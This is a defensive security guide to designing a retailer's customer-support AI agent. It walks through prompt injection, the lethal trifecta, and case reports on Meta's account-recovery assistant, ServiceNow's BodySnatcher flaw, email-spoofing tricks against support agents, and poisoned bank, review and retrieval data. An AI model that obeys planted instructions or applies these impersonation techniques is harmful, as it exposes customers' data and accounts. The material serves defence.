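# Securing a customer-support agent that reads documents, searches the web and sends email

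## The support agent, its data and its attackers

A customer-support agent is a language model that answers customers' messages and acts on them using tools. Tools are functions that the model can request, such as looking up an order or sending an email. After each call, the agent reads the result and chooses its next step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a plain language model by its ability to keep state over several turns, plan a series of actions and change things outside itself.

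The agent's main weakness is that it has to read messages from strangers, because text can steer a language model whoever wrote it. Prompt injection is text written to make the model do something its operator did not intend. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, August 2026) reports that practitioners have ranked it first among the security risks of language-model applications for three years in a row, based on the latest risk list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. No known training or filter stops every attempt, so a secure design has to limit what the agent can do after someone has fooled it, as well as make it harder to fool.

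In our example, an online retailer's agent answers 10,000 emails a day using seven tools. It reads order records with `get_order` and company documents with `search_docs`. It searches the web with `web_search` and opens pages with `fetch_page`. It sends email in the company's name with `send_reply`, issues refunds with `issue_refund`, and hands tickets to staff with `escalate`.

### One late parcel

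On a Thursday a customer writes that a parcel due on Tuesday has not come, and gives the order number. Before the model reads anything, the retailer's account system matches the sender to an account. That account is the verified customer for this ticket. The company's own systems have established it, and the model cannot change it. The agent then works through these steps:

| Step | Data | Who could have written it | Permission used |
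|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The complaint and the order number | Anyone with an email address | Read this ticket |
| `get_order` | Name, address, items, carrier, tracking number, delivery note | Company systems, except for the note, which the customer typed | Read the verified customer's orders |
| `search_docs` | The late-delivery policy | Authorised staff | Read approved support documents |
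| `fetch_page` | The carrier's tracking page | The carrier, or anyone who can place text on its site | Send a web request that contains the tracking number |
| `send_reply` | An apology and a new delivery date | The model | Send one email to the verified customer |

The tracking page gives Friday as the new date. The policy offers a refund of the delivery charge only from the fifth day of delay, so the agent apologises, passes on the date and does not call `issue_refund`. It doesn't need `web_search` either, though it might if a storm had closed the carrier's depot and the tracking page had not been updated.

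Internal content is text that only authorised staff or company systems can write, such as the late-delivery policy. External content is any text that someone outside the company could have written, wherever it is now stored. The delivery note, for example, is external because a stranger with a shopping account wrote it, even though it is stored in the company's own database.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust, and where something must check it. This ticket crosses a boundary when the email arrives, when the carrier's page arrives, whenever the model calls a tool, and when the reply goes out. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its current task needs. Here the agent needs access to one customer's orders, the support documents, one carrier's site and one recipient. It does not need the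 power to pay refunds to handle a late parcel on its second day.

Such limits are harder to bypass when program code enforces them than when they are only written in the model's instructions. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of conversational agents, includes a written policy for a retail support agent much like this one. The agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer supplies a user ID. It may help only one customer per conversation, must list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, and must pass any request it cannot handle to a human. These rules are all in the model's instructions, so they hold only as long as the model follows them. The exchange tool in the older *τ-bench* (2024) has some of its rules in program code. It returns an error unless the order exists and has arrived, and it looks for the payment method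 on the account that placed the order. No wording in an email can change those checks, but the tool relies on the model to establish who is asking. In the retailer's design, that is the job of the policy layer, which is ordinary program code between the model and its tools that allows, changes or blocks each call.

### Why a model follows the wrong text

The model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's email, the order record and the carrier's page as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. It predicts each next token from everything before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command to the database. Developers can prevent SQL injection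 with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

Developers try to supply the missing boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far models rely on these tags to identify the source of text. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal states, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then wrapped real user messages in tool tags, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains text that sounds like a customer's request. Across four models, the classifiers still rated the text 76 to 88% likely to be user text and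 never more than 20% likely to be tool output, so how the text sounded had outweighed its label. The same measure predicted which attacks on an agent would work. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to the largest commercial systems.

Earlier work supports this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for separating instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that was both reliable and still useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the model by rotating the numerical representation of every token that counts as data, and reports better separation even without special safety training. The weakness may therefore shrink, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove it completely.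 A retailer deploying an agent now has to plan for a model that sometimes follows instructions in text it should treat as data.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a message to the agent. For example, the customer with the late parcel might add a line to their email asking for an answer in rhyme. If the agent replies in rhyme, the email has changed the agent's behaviour in a way the retailer never intended. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives a harmful example, in which an attacker tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails.

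An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that the agent reads while working. For example, the carrier's tracking page might contain a line asking AI assistants to mention its new parcel lockers, and the retailer's reply to a customer might then end with a sentence about lockers. The customer did not write that line and may never have seen it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat, including with web page text that was invisible to the human reader. An agent is hijacked when an attacker's text determines its next actions, whether the injection is direct or indirect.

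Developers sometimes dismiss these risks because they confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker forbids. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes the two in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Jailbreaking a chatbot mostly embarrasses its vendor, but an attacker who hijacks a support agent can harm the retailer's customers.

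### Why support work needs the whole trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker's text can make it fetch private data and send it to someone who should not have it, which security people call exfiltration. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft.

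The retailer cannot remove the agent's access to private data, its exposure to external content or its ability to send information out. The agent needs private data to say where a parcel is, the customer emails it answers are themselves external content, and it has to send information out to reply. `send_reply` is the most obvious way for data to leave, but data can also leave in the address of a `fetch_page` request, in the words the model puts in a search query, or through a link in a reply when the customer clicks on it.

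Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely, and the later Rule of Two turns similar reasoning into a guideline for designers. A support agent can follow Willison's advice only in parts of its work, because the whole system needs private data, strangers' text and outgoing mail. Individual steps may not need all three together. In the table above, for example, reading the carrier's page requires a tracking number but no home address.

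### Sources, sinks and the support worker who gets deceived

The trifecta is about data theft, but a hijacked support agent can also lose money without leaking any data, for example by refunding an order that arrived without problems. Source-sink analysis covers both cases. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The designer lists both and looks for paths from sources to sinks.

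The retailer's sources are the email and its attachments, the customer-written fields in order records, search results, web pages, and any company document containing text pasted from outside. Its sinks are `send_reply`, `issue_refund`, and the two web tools, `fetch_page` and `web_search`, which are also sources. `escalate` is also a sink because it can show an attacker's wording to an employee who assumes the agent wrote it.

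OpenAI compares such an agent with a human support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with outsiders all day, some of whom make threats or falsely claim that a refund never arrived. The employer gives the worker rules but still expects some of the lies to succeed, so other systems cap the refunds one customer can get and flag likely phishing emails to limit the damage one deceived worker can do. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the same position should have, and building those.

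The comparison fits the attacks that OpenAI describes. Early attacks were blunt orders placed on a web page, while recent ones read like ordinary business messages. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that posed as a follow-up on restructuring papers and worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. Filtering out such a message is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI expects a sufficiently capable model to resist deception better than a person would, though such a model is not always affordable for a given application. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of the new risk list, its founder Steve Wilson similarly tells developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

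The retailer is worse off than the comparison suggests in two respects. First, the same model answers all 10,000 emails, so an attacker can refine a message and send it again, whereas a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next. Second, one of OpenAI's safeguards in ChatGPT shows the user what data it is about to send out and asks for consent. This works because the user is normally the person whose data is at stake, but in a support conversation the person giving consent may be the attacker.

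David C suggests judging how bad a hijacking could get by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. This works well for an email from a verified customer, since the agent may then do what that customer could do on the website. The rule is very restrictive for the carrier's page, because the page's author has no right to see any order, but the agent has to combine the page with one.

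### Who attacks, and what they can write to

A stranger with no account can write an email's subject line, body and attachments. The stranger may want customers' data, or may want the retailer's mail system to send a fraudulent message that looks genuine because it comes from the company. Some only want to run up costs with messages that set off long chains of searches. `get_order` should return nothing unless the ticket has a verified customer, which removes much of what a stranger could gain.

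An attacker who is a real customer can pass every identity check. This attacker can write emails, delivery notes, return reasons and anything else the shop lets customers fill in, and the agent will later read some of that text as part of a company record. The attacker wants other people's addresses and orders, or money the retailer does not owe. Limiting which records and how much money one account can reach helps against this attack, whereas better identification does not, because the customer's identity is genuine.

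The impersonator poses as someone else to redirect a parcel, collect a refund or learn where that person lives. The identity rule in *τ²-Bench* accepts a name and a zip code, which are on the label of every parcel the retailer ships and which a neighbour or former partner would know anyway. The rule is adequate for the benchmark, which tests whether agents follow rules, but a retailer should not copy it.

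Attackers who write web pages or records may never contact the retailer. They can put text on a site that `web_search` finds, in an outside seller's product description, or in a supplier's manual that staff have filed among the company documents. Greshake and colleagues note that attackers can use search-engine optimisation to get their pages retrieved, and can hide text in images. Attackers may want to send customers to a scam site under the retailer's name, or to collect data. The agent's reply goes to the customer, so an attacker who wants data needs another way to receive it, such as a web request or a link. The person who wrote the ticket is then a victim, and checking their identity reveals nothing wrong.

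### Kinds of evidence

A case report, in which researchers or a company describe an attack on a particular product, shows that the attack is possible but not how often it happens. Controlled experiments give rates, but only for the models and attacks that the experimenters chose. Design analysis traces what a hijacked agent could reach, though it can miss paths that nobody thought of. Observation of running systems records only the real attempts that someone noticed. Incident counts are hard to interpret. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases for its 2026 list, according to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on that record alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. The count would look the same if attacks were rare or if most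 victims never found out. Academic surveys also have gaps. Chu's literature search largely excluded conference talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, where many attacks on real products first appear.

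## Case reports: support agents that acted for the wrong person

The retailer's systems identify the customer before the model reads an email. Support agents at other companies have skipped that step or done it badly, then carried out ordinary requests for the wrong person. The best-documented case happened at Meta in the spring of 2026.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant, promising faster recovery for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March 2026, Meta said it was extending the assistant to all accounts on both services, with the ability to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*.

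On 31 May, instructions for stealing accounts through the assistant spread across several Telegram channels, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day. In a video posted there, the attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear near the account owner's home town. The attacker started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, a button for setting a new password appeared. TechCrunch confirmed that the attacker's mailbox had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

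The exchange of codes proved only that the attacker could read the attacker's own mail, though it resembled an identity check. The system did not compare the new address with the one on file. Meta gave this as the cause in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. Meta said that the assistant itself had worked as intended, and that a bug in a separate part of the code let the system send reset links to addresses with no connection to the account.

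The request in the video was plain apart from the false claim to own the account, though much of the press coverage described hackers tricking a chatbot. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argues that Meta had probably blocked this one tactic, that nobody can block such tactics as a class, and that language-model chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this work. He is right about persuasion, but a program that compares two addresses gives the same answer however the request is worded. We have only Meta's word that a bug was responsible, and Meta has an interest in blaming a bug rather than its AI product. Whether the bug or the model was at fault, code has to compare the addresses before every reset.

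The accounts hijacked around that weekend included the Obama White House's, which had been unused since 2017, and those of the retailer Sephora, the security researcher Jane Wong, and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the White House hack but disputed that the attackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Other thieves wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The group behind the video claimed that its stolen names could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

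Attackers could trigger a reset on an account protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, but they could not get in. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say so, and the hackers who released the video said the same. Krebs on Security judges that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the takeovers. The login system asked for the second factor after the reset, so attackers could not use the faulty recovery path to skip it.

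Meta says it disabled the assistant on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, and cancelled every reset link issued through the faulty path. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. On 2 June more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Meta had also added a new security check to all potentially affected accounts, so some of those users may have been locked out by the check rather than by attackers. The company promised to fix the address check before restoring the tool, and began reviewing similar recovery tools on its other services.

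Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and dates the breach to 17 April, so the abuse ran for 44 days before Meta discovered it. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that people were discussing the method on Telegram in late March. The entry does not specify whether the total is worldwide. News outlets also differ on whether it is a minimum or a maximum. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives "at least" 20,225, while The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over 20,000 accounts* uses both readings. Meta called its figure of 37 for Nebraska an upper bound, because the rightful owners may have made some of the logins. If Meta counted the same way everywhere,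 20,225 is an upper bound on takeovers but not on wrongly issued resets, because the Nebraska figure leaves out everyone whose second factor kept the attacker out.

Human support agents can also act for the wrong person, so The Next Web is too generous in holding that one would have verified the caller. Thieves used to obtain valuable usernames by bribing phone company staff to transfer a victim's number, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can talk human support staff into the same mistake the assistant made. The assistant differed in volume, as the Maine total averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days.

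### ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run internal support desks. It includes a chatbot, Virtual Agent, that employees can reach from other programs such as Slack. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, by Aaron Costello, describes a flaw called BodySnatcher that let a stranger use the chatbot while posing as any employee. An attacker who had a widely shared key needed to know only the victim's address, whereas Meta's system trusted an address that the attacker had supplied.

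An outside program had to present a secret key to Virtual Agent to show that it was an approved integration. For a new group of integrations meant for AI agents, ServiceNow had shipped the same key to every customer, so anyone who obtained one copy could contact the chatbot at any organisation where those integrations were active. To link the outside user to an employee's account, the system then asked only for an email address, with no password or second factor, even where the organisation required both at its normal login. The address did not prove the user's identity, because colleagues, suppliers and anyone with the employee's business card may know it.

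Costello rates these two weaknesses as fairly minor on their own. An attacker could write to the IT staff under a trusted name but could not see their answers. The weaknesses became dangerous because the same interface could also start AI agents. One of these, an example that ServiceNow installed for every customer of its AI application, could create records in any table. Costello had it create a new user and make that user an administrator. ServiceNow had configured the agent to ask for confirmation before each change. Costello never saw the questions, but he could still send approvals through the same channel and under the same false identity. Similarly, the explicit "yes" that *τ²-Bench* requires before a change catches misunderstandings but does not stop an impersonator, who can also say "yes".

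AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the key and removing the powerful example agent. AppOmni argues that requiring a second factor when accounts are linked would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. It says that requiring the company's usual login would not have, because the attacker could have told the agent to open another way in. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow systems, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't* points out that the official vulnerability record is more restrained and describes an attacker who can do whatever the impersonated user is allowed to do. BodySnatcher was a researcher's demonstration, unlike the Meta case, which had victims, and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow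 user impersonation* reported no known exploitation at the time of disclosure.

### Identity failures in support by email

The retailer's agent works by email, where a sender can type any address into the From line. At the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, presented attacks on support agents. The attacks had earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the findings, many of which concern identity.

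In the simplest case, the attacker forges the sender's address. One chatbot emailed transcripts to customers and let them continue the conversation by email. It did not properly check the address in the From line, so researchers could write as a customer and make the company's own support address send that customer a phishing message. If such an agent can also read bills or change a profile, the attacker can use it to do those things too.

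Someone who forges an email from a customer does not normally see the agent's answer, because it goes to the real customer. The researchers got around this by adding their own address to the CC line of a forged message. Some agents then copied them on the reply, which contained the customer's private data.

Some companies authenticate incoming mail, which stops simple forgery. The researchers got past such a check with a message that had several sender addresses, because each program used a different part of the message to identify the sender. The check verified an address at a domain the attacker controlled, the agent looked up the account belonging to another address, and the reply went to the address in a third field, which the attacker had also filled in.

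Automatic replies can defeat authentication that works correctly. An attacker posing as the support department emails a customer whose out-of-office reply is on, and puts a request in the subject line. The customer's mail system replies to the support address and repeats the subject. The agent then receives the attacker's request in a correctly signed email from the customer's mailbox, although the customer has done nothing.

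Another attack exploits comments in email addresses and does not require the attacker to pose as anyone. The email format allows comments inside an address, and mail software ignores them when delivering a message. One agent copied an address, including its comment, into a request to the company's servers, where a different program read part of the comment as a second address. The servers then returned the profile of the person at that second address. The attack worked because the programs followed different rules for reading addresses.

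The same quirk can reset a limit on retries. One agent required an emailed code to change a phone number and blocked users after a few wrong guesses. When the researchers added a comment to the email address, the agent treated it as a new address and allowed three more guesses at the same code. The attack fails if the system issues a new code for each attempt. On automated phone lines, an attacker can get around the limit by hanging up and calling again. The researchers took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values.

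Like other case reports, these do not show how often such failures occur. Researchers who work for bounties choose their targets, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not count the agents that resisted or the attempts that failed. They also leave most of the companies unnamed, so outsiders cannot check how widespread a flaw was or whether the company has fixed it. AppOmni examined a single platform that it already knew well. The Meta case has an official count, but Meta discovered the abuse the same day word of it spread on Telegram, and quieter abuse elsewhere may never become public. Still, most of the fixes take only a few lines of ordinary code, so a retailer does not need to know how common the failures are before making them.

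### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope sender during delivery, for example to return a message that cannot be delivered. Readers normally see only the other address, in the From line. A sender can write anything in either, so internet engineers added three checks, all of which depend on records that a domain's owner publishes.

| Standard | What the receiving server checks | What a pass leaves open |
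|---|---|---|
| SPF, Sender Policy Framework (RFC 7208) | Whether the domain in the envelope sender allows this server to send its mail | The From line may show a different domain |
| DKIM, DomainKeys Identified Mail (RFC 6376) | Whether a digital signature by some domain fits the message body and selected header lines | The signing domain may differ from the one in the From line |
| DMARC, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (first published as RFC 7489) | Whether SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the one in the From line | Which user of that domain sent the message, and why |

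Only SPF validates the envelope sender, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that DKIM does too. DKIM validates the domain that signed the message, which can be an attacker's own. Only DMARC ties either result to the address that people and agents see, so "SPF passed" or "DKIM passed" alone doesn't prove that the message came from that address. The article also presents messages with several From lines as permitted, but RFC 5322, the current message format, requires exactly one. That line may list several authors. Real customers hardly ever need this, so the retailer can refuse to identify anyone from such a message.

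A forged email can fail DMARC and still arrive. The domain's owner publishes a policy asking receivers to reject failing mail, treat it as suspicious or do nothing special, and many owners choose the last. The retailer's code therefore has to check the DMARC result rather than treat delivery as a pass. It should use the result recorded by the retailer's own mail server, because an attacker can write a favourable result into the message before sending it. A failure does not prove forgery, since forwarding and mailing lists can also cause one. Forwarding often breaks SPF because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list, and mailing lists that alter a message break its DKIM signature. If the check fails, the code should treat the sender as unknown.

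A DMARC pass verifies only the sender's domain. Whether one user of a mail provider can send as another depends on the provider's rules, which DMARC does not cover. At best, the retailer learns that the message came from the customer's mailbox, but a former partner who still has the password or a thief with an unlocked phone can send from it too. In the out-of-office attack, the mailbox, server and signature are all genuine, and only the request is the attacker's. An honest customer may also forward or quote text that somebody else wrote. The retailer can use authentication to identify which account a ticket belongs to, but the text of the email is still external content and is not evidence of what the account's owner wants.

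### Establishing the verified customer

The retailer's code can close these gaps before the model reads the late-parcel email:

1. It checks that the message has exactly one From address and that the retailer's mail server recorded a DMARC pass for it.
2. It sets automatic replies aside. Well-behaved mail systems mark them with a header line defined for the purpose, though some leave it out.
3. It parses the address once, refuses comments and other rare forms, and converts the rest to a standard form. It uses this form to find the account, and every later step uses the account number instead of the address.
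4. It records the account number on the ticket, outside the model's control, and the tools take the customer's identity from there.
5. It sets the recipient of `send_reply` to the address on file and ignores any copy, sender or reply-to address in the message.

One large email provider ignores dots and tags in the part of an address before the @ sign. If the code removes them from every address to produce a standard form, it may merge two people who use another provider. The safe course is to make only modest changes to addresses, and to make the same changes when a customer registers and whenever the system looks that customer up.

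If a check fails, the ticket has no verified customer. The agent can still explain the late-delivery policy and invite the sender to log in on the website, but it cannot open an order. This will block some honest people, such as a customer who writes from a work address. Even so, an order number, a name or a zip code in the email should not be enough to open an order, for the reasons given earlier about parcel labels.

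The fixed recipient makes a forged question about an order much less useful, because the answer goes to the real customer. But a forged instruction can still cause harm, such as when the agent redirects a parcel or changes a phone number, regardless of who receives the reply. Changes to an account therefore need a fresh check through a contact that was on file before the request arrived. The company's software sends a one-time link or code to that contact and verifies the response itself. It keeps one count of wrong guesses per account across email, chat and phone, and cancels the code after a few failures. In the out-of-office attack, the automatic reply would not contain the code, and in Meta's case, the code would have gone to the owner's mailbox.

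The model can only recognize a request for a new delivery address, explain the procedure and pass the request on. It never determines who a customer is, even from a convincing story, a familiar location or a correct detail about an order, and no tool accepts its output as proof of identity.

These rules are hardest on customers who have lost the mailbox on file, the kind of people for whom Meta built its assistant. Some of them can use a second contact they registered earlier. The others need `escalate` and a member of staff who follows a written procedure to collect evidence beyond the customer's word, notify every old contact, and wait a set period in which the real owner can object. Victims of account theft need that route too. Users whose Instagram accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they could find no way to reach a human, while Wong, a former Meta employee, had her account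 back within about ten minutes, according to Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*. A retailer can be stricter than Instagram about recovery because a shopper who cannot prove ownership can open a new account and loses mainly an order history. Staff can deal with any parcel still on its way.

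## Case reports: hostile text in documents, records and web pages

An agent that knows who sent a ticket can still be attacked through text that other people have put in the material it reads. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in the app of bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers transferred €0.02 to an account and put instructions for the assistant in the description field. When the account holder asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and followed the instructions. The customer then saw a phishing message asking them to log in again.

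The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, so a customer would have had little reason to doubt it. bunq already had filters against prompt injection, which caught a crude attempt but missed a description that resembled ordinary payment data. The bank then changed the assistant, and Vissers and Van hamme confirmed with the bank that the attack no longer worked. This was a controlled demonstration with no reported victims.

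### Stored by the company, written by a stranger

The description was in bunq's own transaction records, but anyone who can send a customer money can write in that field. A developer might wrongly trust the text because of where it is stored, so a designer has to classify content by who could have written it.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a more dangerous version of the problem at a second bank, the firm's own business bank. The bank's assistant displayed text from its data as live web page code, so a hostile invoice or payment reference could run a program in the customer's logged-in session. Payment references cannot contain the characters that such code needs, which protects ordinary software, but the assistant could work out the missing characters. The testers demonstrated the attack with an uploaded PDF that contained white text on a white background. In the payment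 reference test, they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's request to avoid sending too many suspicious transfers through a live bank, so that test does not prove that the transfers alone would have been enough. The bank fixed the display fault two days after the report.

Company websites have the same weakness, because customers write parts of them. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe support agents that relied on a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, and treated everything on the company's domain as company knowledge. In one case, the researchers left a forum comment about a promotional code that did not exist. Once the crawler collected the comment, the agent could cite it to customers who asked about discounts, and staff saw a citation that looked like one to an internal document.

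In another case, the researchers registered a username that matched an address crawlers visit on every run. Their profile page then appeared at that address, and the crawler indexed whatever they wrote in their biography, including instructions that took effect when a customer typed a certain phrase. They also uploaded a file as a profile picture and got an agent to read it as the record of a discount offer.

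An agent can also fetch outside text. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026), the security firm Rein Security found a chain of weaknesses in a major retailer's assistant. The assistant's comparison feature fetched pages from outside the shop, and its search field filtered input less strictly than its chat did. Filtering the chat gives little protection if an attacker can use the search field instead. The researchers worked only within their own session. They did not name the retailer, so outsiders cannot check the account.

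Most of these reports come from firms whose sales benefit if the danger looks widespread. Blue41, which published the bunq case, sells monitoring for AI agents. Intigriti runs bug-bounty programmes, and Rein Security set out to show that gateways, which filter the traffic to and from a language model, are not enough. However, university researchers have also found and measured the same exposure in online shops.

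### How retrieval brings outside text to the model

`search_docs` depends on retrieval, which finds relevant passages in a large collection and gives them to the model along with the customer's question. An outsider can affect each of its three steps:

1. To build the index, a program collects documents, removes the formatting and cuts the text into passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An outsider's text enters here if the program collects a page on which outsiders can write.
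2. To search, the system converts the question into numbers in the same way and picks the passages with the closest match, often the top ten. An outsider who can guess the question can word a passage so that it ranks high.
3. The system then inserts those passages into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The outsider's words now sit beside the company's own, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

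A planted passage can affect one customer after another until someone removes it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies this persistence as a feature of attacks that poison the collection before anyone searches it.

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, most of them used by small businesses and organisations. Fifteen collect text from a website without separating the company's words from customers' reviews. The team then picked 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin, and 36 of them displayed reviews on their product pages. When the team asked each of those 36 shops' chatbots about a particular customer's complaint, 13 answered with details from the reviews. The true number is probably higher, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss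 customers.

Only one of the 15 plugins labelled retrieved text as tool output, which commercial model developers train their models to give the least authority. Seven labelled it as instructions from the operator. The team tested the effect of these labels in a simulated shop with five OpenAI models. Under the least restrictive prompt and with no extra wrapping around the passage, a planted instruction succeeded in 19 of 50 runs with the operator label and in 4 of 50 with the tool label. The tool label is therefore worth using, although it does not stop every attack. Thirteen of the 15 plugins did not show the shop owner which passages the chatbot had used, so the owner would struggle to trace a strange answer back to a planted review.

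### One false passage among 2.68 million

The forum comment about a promotional code worked because the agent believed it, so it did not need to contain an instruction. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) measures how often a single false passage changes an answer. The experiment used 921 factual questions and 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, Korn chose a wrong answer, added one passage that supported it, and checked whether the system gave that answer.

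Korn tried two kinds of passage. One stated the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia. The other was crafted to match the question closely and to dismiss sources with the right answer as out of date. Several system designs faced both attacks, all using the same model, GPT-5-mini. In plain retrieval, the model receives the ten closest passages and answers at once. An agent can instead search again and open individual documents before it answers, as the retailer's agent can. Without an attack, both designs answered about 92% of the questions correctly. The success rates below count only those questions:

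| Measure | Plain retrieval | Agent that can search again |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted passage: how often the search found it | About 100% | About 100% |
| Crafted passage: attack success rate | 81.9% | 43.8% |
| Plain false passage: how often the search found it | About 61.5% | About 61.5% |
| Plain false passage: attack success rate once found | 49.3% | 14.9% |

The agent probably did better because further searches can find more correct passages to weigh against the false one. Another design, which wrote code to compare about 2,600 related passages, reduced the crafted passage's success rate to 24.4%. Korn could not tell whether the method or the larger number of correct passages caused the reduction.

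This single-author preprint tested one model and used a language model to grade the answers. The grades agreed with human judgement 86.5% of the time. Korn also kept only questions for which the ordinary search already found a correct passage, so the false passage always competed with a correct one. A support agent could do worse than these figures suggest when the false passage is about an invented promotional code, because no company document mentions the code and the search would find no correct passage.

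A large document collection may not protect the agent from crafted passages. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of an earlier attack in which the success rate fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. But Korn's crafted passages reached the model almost every time, even from among millions. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a retailer with a few thousand support documents should not rely on the size of its collection for protection.

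### Controls on what the agent reads

The retailer can start with a source register, which lists everything the agent reads, along with each source's owner and who can write to it. If nobody knows who can write to a source, the retailer should treat it as external. Some pages need splitting, such as a product page where the retailer's own description is internal but the reviews below it are external. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype that isolates the user-written parts of a page.

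Internal and external content then go into separate indexes, and `search_docs` searches only the internal one. So a forum comment cannot appear in the results for a question about discounts, however closely it matches the question. If the retailer wants the agent to use reviews or manuals, it can provide a separate search, and the system marks those results as external. That mark has to stay with the text as the agent uses it.

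The register also needs to record who may read each document, which is largely separate from who wrote it. A fraud manual is internal content because only staff can write it, but customers must not learn what is in it. A public review is external content that everyone may read. If the model receives the fraud manual with an instruction to keep it secret, a persuasive email may still get the model to reveal the contents. Before ranking results, the search code should therefore remove documents that the verified customer isn't allowed to see. If the ticket has no verified customer, the code should search only public documents. When staff delete a document or restrict access to it, the system must make the same change to the copy in the index.

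A page should enter the internal index only after its owner has approved the exact version. Automatic crawling skips this step, which is how the forum comment and the profile page got in. The owner has to see the text the model will receive, because a person looking at Positive Security's invoice would not have noticed the white text. Reducing each page to plain text removes scripts, images and layout, and shows the owner hidden words, but it does not make the words safe. The plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied reduced pages to plain text and still passed on the reviews.

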